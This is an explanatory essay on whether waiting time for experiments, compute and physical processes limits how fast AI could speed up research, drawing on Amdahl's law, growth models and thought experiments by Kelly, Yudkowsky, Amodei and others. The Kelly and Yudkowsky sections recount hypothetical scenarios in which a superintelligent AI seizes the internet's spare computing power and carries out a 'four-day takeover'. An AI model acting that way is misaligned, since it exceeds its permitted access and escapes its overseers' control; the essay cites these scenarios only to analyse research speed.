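# Does Waiting Time Limit How Fast AI Can Do Research and Engineering?

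## The claim, and how waiting time limits a speed-up

A research or engineering project usually takes longer than the work it requires. A machine-learning researcher may write the code for an experiment in an afternoon, then wait two days for the result. A biologist may plan a study in a week, then spend months breeding the mice for it. Wall-clock time, the total time from a project's start to its end, has two parts. Doing time is when someone is working on the project. Waiting time is when the project stands still until a computer run finishes, a colleague replies or a physical process completes.

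AI systems have begun to do some of the work that takes up doing time, such as writing code, setting up experiments and filtering data, and they may come to do it many times faster than people. How much sooner projects finish would then depend on how much time they still spend waiting. Some writers conclude that faster AI reasoning, or more chips, would speed up progress far less than one might expect. Others reply that most of the waiting can shrink, overlap with other work or disappear.

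The dispute matters most for AI research because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems contribute to the research that produces better AI systems, which then contribute more. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord describes a chain in which each AI creates the next. He uses "recursive self-improvement" for everything from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it. The AI company Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, a point the company says it has not reached. The broad sense is more useful for questions of speed, since a slow experiment delays the next system whether a human or an AI designed the experiment.

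### A strong form and a weak form

The strong form of the claim is that waiting time already limits the pace of research and engineering, so faster thinking helps little. The weak form is that waiting becomes the limit once thinking takes little time. Someone who holds only the weak form can expect large gains from AI before that point.

The strong form of the claim fits laboratory biology best. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman points out that cell lines have to grow, that mouse colonies need many months to reach the right genotype, and that some disease models give a first meaningful result only after the animals have aged. Ethics approvals and legal agreements between universities over data and materials add more months. Given these waits, AI that reads papers faster seems unlikely to transform such a laboratory. But the list doesn't show how much of a typical project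 each wait takes up, or which waits would remain after a determined attempt to shorten them.

For AI development, the essay *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* comes close to the strong form of the claim. Its author expects models to improve faster with AI help, but argues that once 95% of a process is automated, the remaining 5% can determine its speed. That 5% may be taste, bureaucracy or anything else that needs human time, and the essay calls such bottlenecks "structural, not incidental".

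Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) states the weak form most clearly. It reports interviews, held in March 2024, with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee, each copy thinking 30 times as fast as a human, while the company's supply of computing power grew as before. The company would then have 900 times the cognitive labor, but the researchers guessed that AI progress might go only 2 to 20 times faster, and most of them named the run time of experiments as the main constraint. They stressed how unsure they were, and five people found through the interviewers' own contacts can't settle the size of the effect.

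### Cognition, compute and latency

A laboratory with an urgent question may go a week without an answer for at least three reasons, which look the same from outside. If nobody has worked out which experiment to run or written the code for it, the limit is cognition. If the experiment is ready but the chips are busy or too few, the limit is experiment compute, the computing power available for testing research ideas. If the experiment has all the chips it can use and still takes a week, the limit is latency, the wall-clock time between starting a step and having its result.

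One way to test whether compute or latency limits a laboratory is to give it twice as many chips of the same kind. Compute was the limit if the answer it is waiting for arrives sooner, and latency was the limit if that answer arrives no sooner and the laboratory only gets a second answer alongside it.

The economist Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why the second outcome happens. Training runs and experiments consist partly of computations that must wait for earlier computations. More chips allow more streams of experiments side by side, but it takes an advance such as faster-running chips to compress any one stream. The number of steps that cannot begin before the previous one has given its result is the serial depth of the work. (Trammell treats coordination as a separate bottleneck. A million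 AI researchers help only insofar as they can make different plans and learn from each other's results.)

The test's answer depends on the job and its scale. A training run on eight chips may well finish sooner on sixteen, because each step can be split among them. At some number of chips, the steps can't be split any further, and the run becomes limited by latency instead of compute.

Discussions of AI progress often confuse compute limits with waiting-time limits. Forethought reports the main finding of its interviews under compute, although most of the researchers named run time. One described a backlog of jobs waiting to run, which is a compute limit because twice the chips would clear it in about half the time. Another pointed to robotics, protein folding and the control of fusion reactors, where researchers need data from the physical world and the data come in slowly. Twice the chips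 would not help there. The interviews don't establish which limit applies to a single large experiment that takes weeks.

The distinction between limited compute and waiting time matters because the two limits lead to different forecasts. A software intelligence explosion is an acceleration of AI progress driven by better algorithms on a fixed stock of chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* presents compute as the best objection to it. Waiting time is a separate objection, which would stand even if chips were free. The remedies also differ. An algorithm that needs half as many chips for the same experiment eases a compute shortage at once, but it shortens the wait for a result only if it also reduces the number of sequential steps. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* separates the limits in a thought experiment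 about companies that differ in workforce, serial time and compute.

### What projects wait for

Projects wait for people, for computer runs, for physical processes and, in AI research, for the next AI model.

Waiting for people includes waiting for reviews, approvals, decisions and replies. In software, this wait has become more visible as code gets quicker to write. The essay *Amdahl's law and agentic coding* describes established companies where AI tools produce code quickly, but the changes pile up waiting for human review.

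Computer runs range from automatically building and testing a small code change to training a large model. The build and test take 30 minutes or more in some companies, according to the same essay. Physical processes include cell growth, the ageing of mice and the movements of a robot collecting data.

The wait for the next model is specific to recursive self-improvement. A better training method does not improve the AIs doing the research until someone has trained a model with it and put that model to work. The development cycle is the time from an improvement to its use in building the next system. Some improvements, such as better scaffolding (the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions), avoid most of this wait because they can go into use without a new training run.

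A single delay can combine several kinds of waiting. A biologist who sends samples to a shared sequencing facility waits first for a free machine and then for the machine to finish. The doubling test separates the two, since a second sequencer shortens the queue but not the run. A second colony of mice does not produce the right genotype any sooner, unless breeding more animals happens to produce it in an earlier generation.

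### Amdahl's law and a ten-day project

The standard way to calculate what waiting does to a speed-up comes from computer engineering. Let *p* be the share of a project's original wall-clock time that is doing time, and let *s* be the factor by which the doing gets faster. If the waits stay as they are, and each part of the project follows the one before, the whole project gets faster by

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

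This is Amdahl's law. As *s* grows without limit, S approaches 1/(1 − p) and goes no higher.

A hypothetical ten-day project consists of two days of work and eight days of waiting, so *p* is 0.2. If an AI system does the work 100 times faster, in 0.02 days, the project takes 8.02 days, a speed-up of about 1.25. A system that did the work a million times faster would save less than half an hour more.

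Suppose the eight days of waiting consist of four days for people, three for computer runs and one for a physical process. Suppose also that AI reviewers replace most of the human ones, which cuts the four days to 0.2, and that smaller or better-planned runs take two days instead of three. The physical process still takes one day.

| Part of the project | Days at the start | Doing 100 times faster | Waits cut as well |
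|---|---|---|---|
| Doing | 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Waiting for people | 4 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Waiting for runs | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Waiting for a physical process | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 8.02 | 3.22 |
| Speed-up | 1 | 1.25 | 3.1 |

The same AI system gives a speed-up of 1.25 if the waits are fixed and 3.1 if they can be cut. Cutting the waits without any faster thinking would reduce the total to 5.2 days, a speed-up of 1.9. The two changes together achieve more than the product of their separate effects (about 2.4), because each one shortens the time that limited the gain from the other. Computer runs now take up more than 60% of the remaining time, so they are the next thing to shorten. Even if everything else took no time, the one-day physical process would limit the speed-up to ten.

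The numbers are made up, and the conclusion is sensitive to them. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy (2025) guesses that perhaps 90% of the bottleneck in mathematics is thinking and routine mathematical labor, and that AI could plausibly accelerate the field tenfold. That is the most the formula allows when *p* is 0.9. He expects much less for drugs and materials, because a promising candidate designed in hours still has to be tested physically. Measured shares of waiting, where they exist, are better evidence than such guesses.

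Because *p* is a share of time, the argument that the last 5% of a process sets the speed depends on how long that 5% takes. If it takes 5% of the time, the maximum speed-up is 20-fold, as in a Saylor Academy course text's example of a computer program. A 20-fold acceleration of AI research would hardly support the strong form of the claim. If 5% of the steps take half the time, the maximum speed-up is twofold.

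In Forethought's interviews, one researcher thought the imagined workforce would make a major project go 50% faster, while another expected it to go ten times as fast. If thinking were 30 times faster and the waits stayed fixed, a 50% speed-up would mean that doing time was about a third of the project, and a tenfold speed-up would mean that it was over nine-tenths. But the second researcher also thought that experiments free of bugs would take between a fifth and a half of the time, so the waits were not fixed in that estimate. The two researchers may disagree about how much of a project is waiting, or about how much of the waiting would remain.

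Gene Amdahl (1967), the computer designer for whom the law is named, also thought the slow part could shrink. He observed that about 40% of the instructions in production computing went to data housekeeping, which appeared to be sequential, so extra processors could not share it. If that share stayed the same, it would limit the speed-up to 2.5 times. Amdahl allowed that a dedicated system might halve the housekeeping, but thought a cut to a third highly improbable, and arrived at a ceiling of five to seven times. He argued that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing improves by nearly as much.

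### More results at once, or one result sooner

Throughput is the number of results finished per unit of time, however long each one takes. If a company runs fifty of the original ten-day projects at once instead of one, its throughput rises fiftyfold, but each project still takes ten days.

Whether that counts as faster progress depends on whether the projects need each other's results. If they test fifty independent candidates for a new battery material, the company learns in ten days what would have taken 500 days one at a time. If each project needs the result of the one before it, the serial depth is fifty and the chain takes 500 days however many teams are available. Doing the work faster alone shortens the chain to 401 days, and the shorter waits in the example bring it to 161. A team can also save time by trying several possible next experiments at once, though it will never use some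 of the results.

The fifty projects also have to differ from one another. Trammell notes that doubling the inputs to ordinary production at least doubles the output, whereas two research teams that write the same paper have produced little more than one. He gives the example of raising productivity at a robot factory. No matter how many of today's engineers joined the effort, with today's tools, productivity would not double in ten minutes, because someone has to identify, build and test the improvements, probably over several rounds. Better tools can raise the ceiling. For example, a good enough simulator of the production line would allow more of the testing to happen in parallel.

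Most real projects contain some steps that must happen in order and some that can happen at the same time. The critical path, which is the longest chain of steps that must happen in order, determines the shortest possible duration. In the ten-day project, every part followed the one before. If the three days of runs could happen during the four days of waiting for people, the project would take seven days without any step getting faster. Shortening the runs from three days to two would then save no time, because the runs would no longer be on the critical path. Adding up all the waits in a project can therefore overstate how much they delay it.

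### Rearranging the work

Amdahl's formula compares the same work before and after a speed-up. People rarely go on doing the same work once part of it takes less time, which is the main reason the formula can understate the gain.

Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, made the point with measurements from Sandia National Laboratories. In his group's three physics programs, the serial part took 0.4 to 0.8% of the time. Amdahl's formula limits such programs to a speed-up of roughly 110 to 200 on 1,024 processors, but Gustafson reported speed-ups between 1,016 and 1,021. The speed-ups were higher because users ran a larger problem, with a finer grid for example, in about the same time, rather than the old problem in less time. The parallel part of the work grew with the machine while the serial part stayed roughly the same. If *s′* and *p′* are the serial and parallel shares of the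 time on the new machine, and N is the number of processors, the scaled speed-up is *s′* + *p′*N.

Applied to the ten-day project, Gustafson's approach keeps the ten days and fills the two not spent waiting with work that would once have taken 200 days. By his measure the team now does 20.8 times as much, whereas Amdahl's formula gave a speed-up of 1.25 for the same AI system. But the project still takes ten days, and 200 days of thought around the same eight days of waiting are not necessarily worth as much as twenty projects. Gustafson's users wanted a finer grid, which the additional processors supplied. A research team mostly wants to know what happens in the next experiment, and it still has to wait to find out.

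More thinking can still replace some experiments. A team might choose better experiments, learn more from each result, or find a bug before it ruins a week's run. *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction* says that excellent choices of experiments could partly make up for slow coding and slow runs, but that the slowest step can still hold back a complex process. It is unclear how much better choices could make up. When Forethought asked about better-designed experiments, two of the five researchers estimated a gain of around 10 to 15% for the experimental part of a project, and two others estimated a factor of two or more.

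Rearranging the work also takes time. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* cites the Indian pharmaceutical industry of the 1990s as a precedent. The industry got around Western research bottlenecks by inventing far cheaper manufacturing processes, but this took years of trial, dealing with regulators and institutional change. In the essay on agentic coding, the author regards slow software reviews and builds as probably temporary, and expects AI agents to help rebuild the process that now slows them down. Both may be right about their own cases, since a software company can replace its build system without asking a regulator.

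## Thought experiments about much faster minds

Well before AI systems could do any research, writers were asking what a much faster or smarter mind could achieve if experiments took as long as ever. They had no measurements, so each argument depends on a premise about how research works. A simple expression helps to compare the premises. Suppose a project needs *n* rounds of experiments that must follow one another, and each round takes *t* days of work and *w* days of waiting. The project then takes

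n × (t + w)

days. Faster thinking shortens *t*. The dispute is over whether it also reduces *n* and *w*. In the chain of fifty ten-day projects, doing the work 100 times faster cut the total from 500 days to 401. If better thinking also made ten rounds enough, the total would be about 80 days.

### Experiments that thinking cannot replace

The technology writer Kevin Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog The Technium, he criticized a scenario popular among people who expected self-improving machines to make technical progress almost instant. In it, a smarter-than-human AI takes over the internet's unused computing power within hours, spends a few more hours working out how proteins fold, and emails orders for proteins to a dozen laboratories. The proteins arrive by courier two days later and assemble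 themselves into a device that can build more advanced nanotechnology. Kelly predicted that if such an AI appeared on 12 February 2045, "not much" would happen the next day.

Kelly argued that some knowledge requires data nobody has yet, so physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He added that experiments on living things take days, months or years because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. He didn't think simulation avoids the problem, because a simulated cell can run much faster than a real one but still has to be checked against real cells. Researchers need those checks to build a simulation, but perhaps need fewer to use it. Once they trust a model for some purpose, they can use it to answer many questions without a new check each time.

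In the expression above, Kelly holds *w* fixed and assumes that *n* is large, but he never estimates *n* beyond saying that immortality would take many generations of experiments. His conclusion is milder than his tone. He hopes that AI will significantly accelerate discovery and denies only that it will be instant, so an AI that made biology ten times faster would not prove him wrong. His restatements claim even less. The Technium's *The Thinkism Fallacy* adds imagination, perseverance and experience to the things research needs besides intelligence. Boing Boing (2017) reprinted a list in which the claim is "Intelligences are only one factor in progress", which could be true even if intelligence were the scarcest factor.

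Part of the scenario Kelly mocked has come true. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, points out that AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, far outperformed decades of careful physics modeling. But AlphaFold learned from structures that laboratories had already measured, so both sides can cite it as evidence. A fairer test of Kelly's premise would be to pick a question that biologists have since answered, give an AI only the data from before the decisive experiments, and count how many of those experiments it could have skipped.

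### Why speed differs from numbers

A thousand researchers and one researcher who thinks a thousand times faster supply the same total hours of thought. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the fast researcher is usually worth more. He treats time as an economic resource, "the ability for events to happen one after another". A fast processor can do the work of several slow ones by taking their tasks in turn, but the reverse isn't always possible.

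His industrial example is the chipmaker Intel, which has not hired twice as many researchers to produce new generations of chips twice as fast. He infers that Intel expects its best returns from discoveries that build on earlier ones. (Carl Shulman, commenting on a draft, suggested that Intel may also be waiting for discoveries made elsewhere.) Computers could run much longer chains of steps, each depending on the last, than brains can in the same time. A neuron fires about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second takes at most about a hundred steps in sequence. A processor of 2013 could run about 10¹⁴ steps in a day, or roughly a billion a second.

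Those steps are all internal, however, and Yudkowsky grants that in some fields fast thought may be of little use without fast sensors and fast hands. He writes that astronomers who thought twice as fast would be twice as frustrated about telescope time. Mathematics is at the other extreme, since it needs almost nothing except thought.

For the fields in between, he proposes checking whether the instruments run around the clock. Observatories and particle accelerators do, but most laboratories close at night so that their researchers can sleep. He concludes that researchers' minds limit most laboratories more than instruments do, because people who needed no sleep would get more done. But closing at night shows only that the instruments have spare capacity. Waiting may still limit the work, since mice keep ageing overnight and a biologist may go home because there is nothing to do until the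 cells have grown. A better test would be to add a night shift to some laboratories and see whether their projects finish sooner.

Yudkowsky also expects *w* to fall. He argues that people have had little reason to build faster instruments while slow human brains did the thinking, and that once instruments become the limit, sensible investors will fund faster ones. But he admits that new instruments take longer to build than new software. He compares this delay to the small share of neutrons in a nuclear reactor that arrive late and keep the chain reaction from running away. Even so, he pictures a fast AI as a civilization in a box with slow internet access, using every message to find quicker ways to act on the world. He imagines one remarking that its four-day takeover included twenty thousand subjective years of waiting for proteins to arrive, which would mean it thinks nearly two million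 times as fast as a person.

This argument assumes that faster ways to act exist and can be found using the slow ones already available. Yudkowsky suggested that if predicting protein structure turned out to be a purely cognitive problem, molecular nanotechnology would probably follow very soon. Structure prediction has since improved enormously, but molecular nanotechnology has not followed. This is only weak evidence against his claim, because he was assuming that a superintelligence would do the remaining steps.

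### Whether laboratories have reached the limit already

Another argument is that experiments must have room to get faster, because hardly anyone has had to try to speed them up. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel (2011) were replying to the futurist Anders Sandberg's list of things that might limit how fast machine intelligence can amplify itself, including economic growth, investment, the gathering of empirical information, software complexity, hardware, bandwidth and the speed of light.

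Most of their answers are short. A working human-level AI would attract all the money it needed. If it required a supercomputer, there would be few copies at first, which would slow only the early stages. Bandwidth between AIs would matter little because research divides into separate parts. Signals in the brain travel so slowly that a machine could think perhaps a thousand times faster before the speed of light limited it. And if the software proved too complex to improve, the AI could move to faster hardware.

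That last answer depends partly on how long experiments take, because the authors say elsewhere that an AI would need a hardware laboratory to develop faster hardware, and that some of its experiments might be slow. They observe that companies complain that researchers are scarce and expensive, not that nature is too slow. If a shortage of scientists is holding research back, it would be a strange coincidence if laboratories had also found the fastest possible way to run every experiment. More scientists, or better ones, would find faster methods. For example, instead of waiting for a silicon crystal to grow, an AI might devise a tiny experiment that gives the same information sooner.

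The coincidence argument establishes that some experiments could be faster, but not by how much, and Loosemore and Goertzel are defending a speed-up of a hundred to a thousand times. If clever methods could cut waits only to a third, there would be no coincidence to explain, but there would be no thousandfold speed-up either. In their conclusion, Loosemore and Goertzel write that a thousand years of science might arrive in one year, but they assume that the speed of physical experiments does not become a significant factor, which is the point in dispute.

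Some processes also stop working when hurried. A commenter on *New report*, the post that announced Yudkowsky's paper, described a laboratory that had altered a gene so that cells would read it extremely fast. The cells produced the right sequence, but the protein didn't work because it emerged too quickly for each part to fold before the next appeared. One anecdote proves little about experiments in general. A history of how long a field took to answer the same kind of question as its workforce grew would be better evidence, because it would show how much adding researchers has shortened the waits.

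### Learning more from fewer experiments

Yudkowsky later wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares. Its online supplement, under the heading *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, first concedes that minds that think a thousand times faster than people would not produce technology a thousand times faster. It gives the example of a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to an hour and twelve minutes, because choosing the groceries still takes an hour.

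The supplement then argues that the analogy overstates the limit, because a researcher can sometimes replace an experiment with more thought, while a shopper can't replace the hour in the shop by thinking harder during the drive. A good enough thinker may reduce *n* by finding that earlier observations already contain the answer, or by building a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right, instead of testing them. It may also find a quicker test that is just as reliable, or a quicker way to run the same test, such as ordering a single bacterium that makes every drug it wants to try instead of ordering the drugs separately. It may also run many quick, unreliable tests in parallel, or combine several tests in one experiment and separate the results afterwards.

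People already plan more carefully when each trial takes a lot of time or money. Software engineers try things constantly because a failed attempt takes almost no time or money. The builders of space probes spend years on the design, include as many instruments as they can, and make the equipment adjustable from Earth in case someone has a new idea later. To a mind that thinks 10,000 times faster than a person, a one-day experiment would seem to last 27 years, so such a mind would have reason to plan every experiment as carefully as a space mission.

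Two historical cases in the supplement are less convincing. Researchers on the Human Genome Project mapped most of the genome in its last two years, using improved methods. That shows how much methods can improve during a project, but the whole project still took thirteen of the fifteen years planned. Genome sequencing is also unusually easy to divide, because many machines can read different fragments at once.

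The Einstein example is about how much can be learned from existing data. Astronomers tested general relativity on new data during the solar eclipse of 1919. The supplement argues that waiting for the eclipse held up little science, since the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not, and careful thinkers could see that it was right. But Einstein worked on a problem where a compact theory makes precise predictions and a few good measurements can decide between rival theories. Kelly's examples come from ageing and cancer, where no such theory exists. How much an AI could deduce from old data may therefore differ greatly between fields.

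This premise is the easiest to test. Before a laboratory runs a set of experiments, an AI could write down what it expects and how confident it is. If its confident predictions were nearly always right, the laboratory could skip the experiments it was confident about, and *n* would fall. If most of the surprising results contradicted confident predictions, thinking would not have replaced the experiments, however plausible the reasoning looked.

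### A fixed delay with many projects side by side

Amodei's essay takes a position between Kelly's and Yudkowsky's. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than people, and asks what would hold it back. The first limit he lists is the speed of the outside world. Cells, animals, hardware and people respond at their own pace, and many experiments have to build on earlier ones. He also lists missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Some of these limits loosen with time, since the AI can design cell-culture experiments that replace ones on live animals, or help build a bigger particle accelerator.

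For biology, Amodei guesses that such an AI could achieve the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He argues that more than half of progress comes from perhaps one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering cells. He thinks more talented researchers would make these discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests that they depend on skill rather than luck or long searches. They also often come late. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. Better thinking might not have removed all of that delay, because biologists first knew CRISPR only as an odd repeated pattern in DNA, and experiments did not show that it protects bacteria from viruses until the 2000s.

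Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very skeptical of 100 years in one, even though a thousand years in ten is the same average rate. He believes that experiments have a delay that can't be removed and must be repeated a certain number of times, but that a great many projects can run in parallel. If a drug needs three attempts, one after another, and each takes a year, no number of parallel projects will deliver it in the first year. A decade is long enough to develop three such drugs in sequence, and thousands in parallel.

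In the LessWrong discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace*, one reader doubted that anyone could be confident the bottlenecks would be unavoidable given many times more intellectual labor than civilization has spent on any topic. That is a fair objection to a claim of certainty, but Amodei calls his figures guesses and expects intelligence to find ways around many of the limits. His estimate depends more on the premise that most major discoveries in biology are independent of each other. Historians could check this by tracing which past discoveries relied on earlier ones. If the longest chain of dependent discoveries in a century of biology had five links, compressing the century into a decade would leave two years for each link, while a chain of fifty would leave about ten weeks for each.

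### The slow corporation

The other thought experiments start from faster minds. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, which Ryan Greenblatt wrote in 2025 with help from Eli Lifland, also covers what slower minds would achieve. It compares three imaginary AI companies with the same total computing, measured in years of use of Nvidia's H100 AI chip.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
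|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | All at the median of a leading AI company | Typical of a leading AI company that has hired rapidly | All at the level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers who think 50 times as fast as people. Each calendar year is 50 years to them, so 10 million chips give them only as much computing per subjective year as 200,000 chips would give human researchers.

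Greenblatt and Lifland expect SlowCorp to do badly, and guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp does in its week. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so they expect a further speed-up of at least 10 times, and their best guess is 20. Anyone who thinks slower researchers would cripple a company but faster ones would barely help needs to explain the difference.

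Amdahl's law is one explanation. Suppose that NormalCorp's staff spend half the year working and half waiting for runs, and never do both at once. If they thought 50 times slower and the runs took as long as before, the same progress would take 25.5 years. If they thought 50 times faster, it would still take just over half a year. With these 50-fold changes in thinking speed, progress would be ten times slower if work filled only 18% of the original year, but it would be ten times faster only if work filled 92%. This calculation leaves out the differences in staff numbers and talent, and it assumes that the fast researchers can neither shorten the runs nor make use of the waiting time.

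Greenblatt and Lifland set this problem aside. They ask readers to ignore that a company with 50 years could do a five-year training run, and to ignore any trouble SlowCorp would have fitting its runs into a week. In the comments on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* (2025), one reader said they couldn't do this because ten times as many chips generally don't make a training run ten times as fast. Greenblatt suggested imagining that SlowCorp's chips run 50 times faster and AutomatedCorp's 50 times slower. This fixes the comparison but brings back the waiting, since AutomatedCorp's researchers now wait 50 times as long by their own clocks. The original tenfold guess was for companies without this problem, so it needs to be made again.

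The post gives another argument for symmetry. Aliens who think 50 times slower than people but have the same chips could also wonder whether faster thought would help much. They would be wrong to dismiss it, so people should hesitate to assume that the gains run out at human speed. But the aliens could look at how they spend their time. In the example above, work would fill 98% of it, so they would rightly expect a lot from faster thinking. NormalCorp would have less reason to, because work fills only half of its time.

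Other objections concern compute. If a company balances its spending on staff and chips, adding only staff may achieve little. Greenblatt and Lifland replied that the computing used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an image-recognition network of 2012, so the range in which both inputs matter can't be narrow. A commenter answered that the scarce input may be experiments close to the size of the largest current models, and that the number of these has not grown in the same way because the models grew too. Researchers could hardly have developed today's reasoning models by experimenting on GPT-2, a small language model of 2019. Greenblatt thought that the AIs could aim for a smaller final model and run many experiments near its size. By his estimate, training with a thousandth of the computing would lose a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which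 a company moving 20 times faster would soon recover.

Another commenter noted that SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher and that nobody today would know how to use that many. A company that had always had that ratio would have automated its experiments and learned to finish training runs in a day. It would still be slower than today's companies, but the commenter could not guess by how much, so got no intuition from the comparison. The objection only partly holds, because AutomatedCorp would have 50 subjective years to adapt.

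Greenblatt and Lifland think real experiments could settle how large the effect is. A company could give several teams the same chips and the same deadline, vary the number and speed of the researchers, and compare their progress. It could also check how often the method that performs best in small runs also performs best in large ones, which would show whether many small runs can replace a few large, slow ones.

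## Growth models with delays and limits on parallel work

The thought experiments relied on intuition for the number of rounds and the length of each wait. Growth models describe the whole loop of recursive self-improvement with equations, so the consequences of different assumptions can be calculated. Most of the parameters are still guesses, but the equations show which guesses matter and when a delay starts to limit the speed of progress.

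Many of these models adapt one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 for ordinary economies. In the notation Ord uses in his Forethought paper on intelligence explosions, technology improves at the rate

δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

In this equation, A is the level of technology (here, the efficiency of AI algorithms), L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β is above zero because ideas get harder to find. Once AIs do the research, more efficient algorithms let more AI researchers run on the same chips, so L rises in proportion to A. In that case, if λ is larger than β, A becomes infinite at a finite date in the model.

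That result depends on the number of researchers growing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes AIs becoming cheaper to run from AIs becoming more capable. Greater capability alone doesn't add researchers, and in a model of this type, growth can't stay exponential with a fixed number of researchers.

Jones's equation doesn't include waiting time. It assumes that a discovery improves the AI researchers as soon as they make it. It also assumes that, with λ at 0.5, a million researchers always make progress a thousand times as fast as one, even over ten minutes. Burtsev and Ord drop the first assumption, and Trammell drops the second.

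### A fixed delay

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, asks what happens to a small lead, meaning a gain over the path that AI progress would otherwise have taken. The lead makes research more productive, which adds to it. But research also gets harder as the field advances, which wears the lead away. He defines a reproduction number

R = strength of the feedback / rate at which research gets harder

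The lead grows if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1. The strength of the feedback is how much an improvement in AI could raise research productivity, multiplied by the share of that gain that remains after testing, integration, training and deployment. That share would be low at a company whose AI proposes excellent ideas that nobody has time to test.

Burtsev's other main variable is the delay τ, in effect the length of the development cycle. When research is very fast, the growth rate of the lead approaches

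ln(R) / τ

This is the growth rate of something that multiplies by R on each pass through the loop, where each pass takes time τ. If R is 2 and τ is six months, the rate is about 1.39 per year, and the lead doubles every six months. A company couldn't shorten the six months however many researchers it added, because each improvement would still take that long to feed back into research.

Solving Burtsev's equation for R = 2 at several speeds shows when the delay matters. At his starting pace, AI would reach human-level general intelligence in 2050 if there were no feedback.

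| Pace of research | Months for the lead to double, with a 6-month delay | With a 3-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Burtsev's starting pace | 108 | 104 |
| 10 times the starting pace | 17 | 14 |
| 100 times | 7 | 4 |
| 1,000 times | 6 | 3 |

At the starting pace, halving the delay saves four months out of nine years, while a tenfold increase in the pace of research saves more than seven years. At 100 times the starting pace, another tenfold increase saves about a month, while halving the delay saves three months. These results support the weak form of the claim about waiting time and count against the strong form, at least for AI research that starts out slow.

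But the limit applies to the lead, not to capability itself. If research is already fast, capability can grow a lot within a single delay. In Burtsev's most extreme scenario, AI goes from his threshold for general intelligence to his threshold for superintelligence in 0.45 years, which is less than one delay.

It is hard to know which row of the table applies to the real world. Burtsev chose six months as a plausible delay and says nobody has direct estimates of the feedback strength or of how quickly research gets harder. He also gives every improvement the same delay, which doesn't fit quick changes such as better scaffolding. R also changes over time in his model, eventually falling below 1 as a research paradigm approaches its limits, unless a breakthrough opens a new one.

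Stronger feedback can make up for a longer delay. Burtsev compares three laboratories that share little, with a delay of 0.3 years, to three that share their advances freely, with a delay of 0.5 years and 20% less research effort. The first group takes 6.1 years to get from general intelligence to superintelligence, and the second takes 2.8. These numbers are illustrative.

### Cycles that get shorter

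Ord lets the length of the cycle change. He starts with the case where every cycle takes the same time. Only a finite number of cycles then fit into any period, and each adds a finite amount, so capability can't reach infinity by any given date. This holds however much each cycle adds, and even if cycles get shorter, as long as they can't go below some minimum length.

Growth to infinity becomes possible if the cycles shrink towards zero so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. Suppose the first cycle takes 6 months and each later one is 20% shorter than the one before. The cycles take 6, 4.8, 3.84 months and so on, and together they take

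6 / (1 − 0.8) = 30 months

By month 30 there would have been infinitely many improvements, so capability would have no limit even if each improvement were the same small size. Ord proves that capability grows without limit in a finite time if and only if the cycle lengths add up to a finite time and the improvements add up to infinity.

Even if each cycle is shorter than the last, capability may not become infinite at any finite date. If the first cycle takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on, the total time grows without limit. The difference between shrinking fast enough and shrinking too slowly is so small that measurements could not show which a real process was doing.

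If no cycle can be shorter than one month, the cycles in the example reach that floor after eight rounds, at about month 25. By month 30 the company has completed 13 cycles instead of infinitely many. Once the cycles stop shortening, capability rises in a straight line if each cycle adds the same amount, and exponentially if each adds the same percentage. If the percentage itself keeps rising, growth is faster than exponential, though still never infinite. Ord thinks a constant percentage is quite plausible. He describes accelerating growth while the cycles shorten, then fast exponential growth, then a levelling off.

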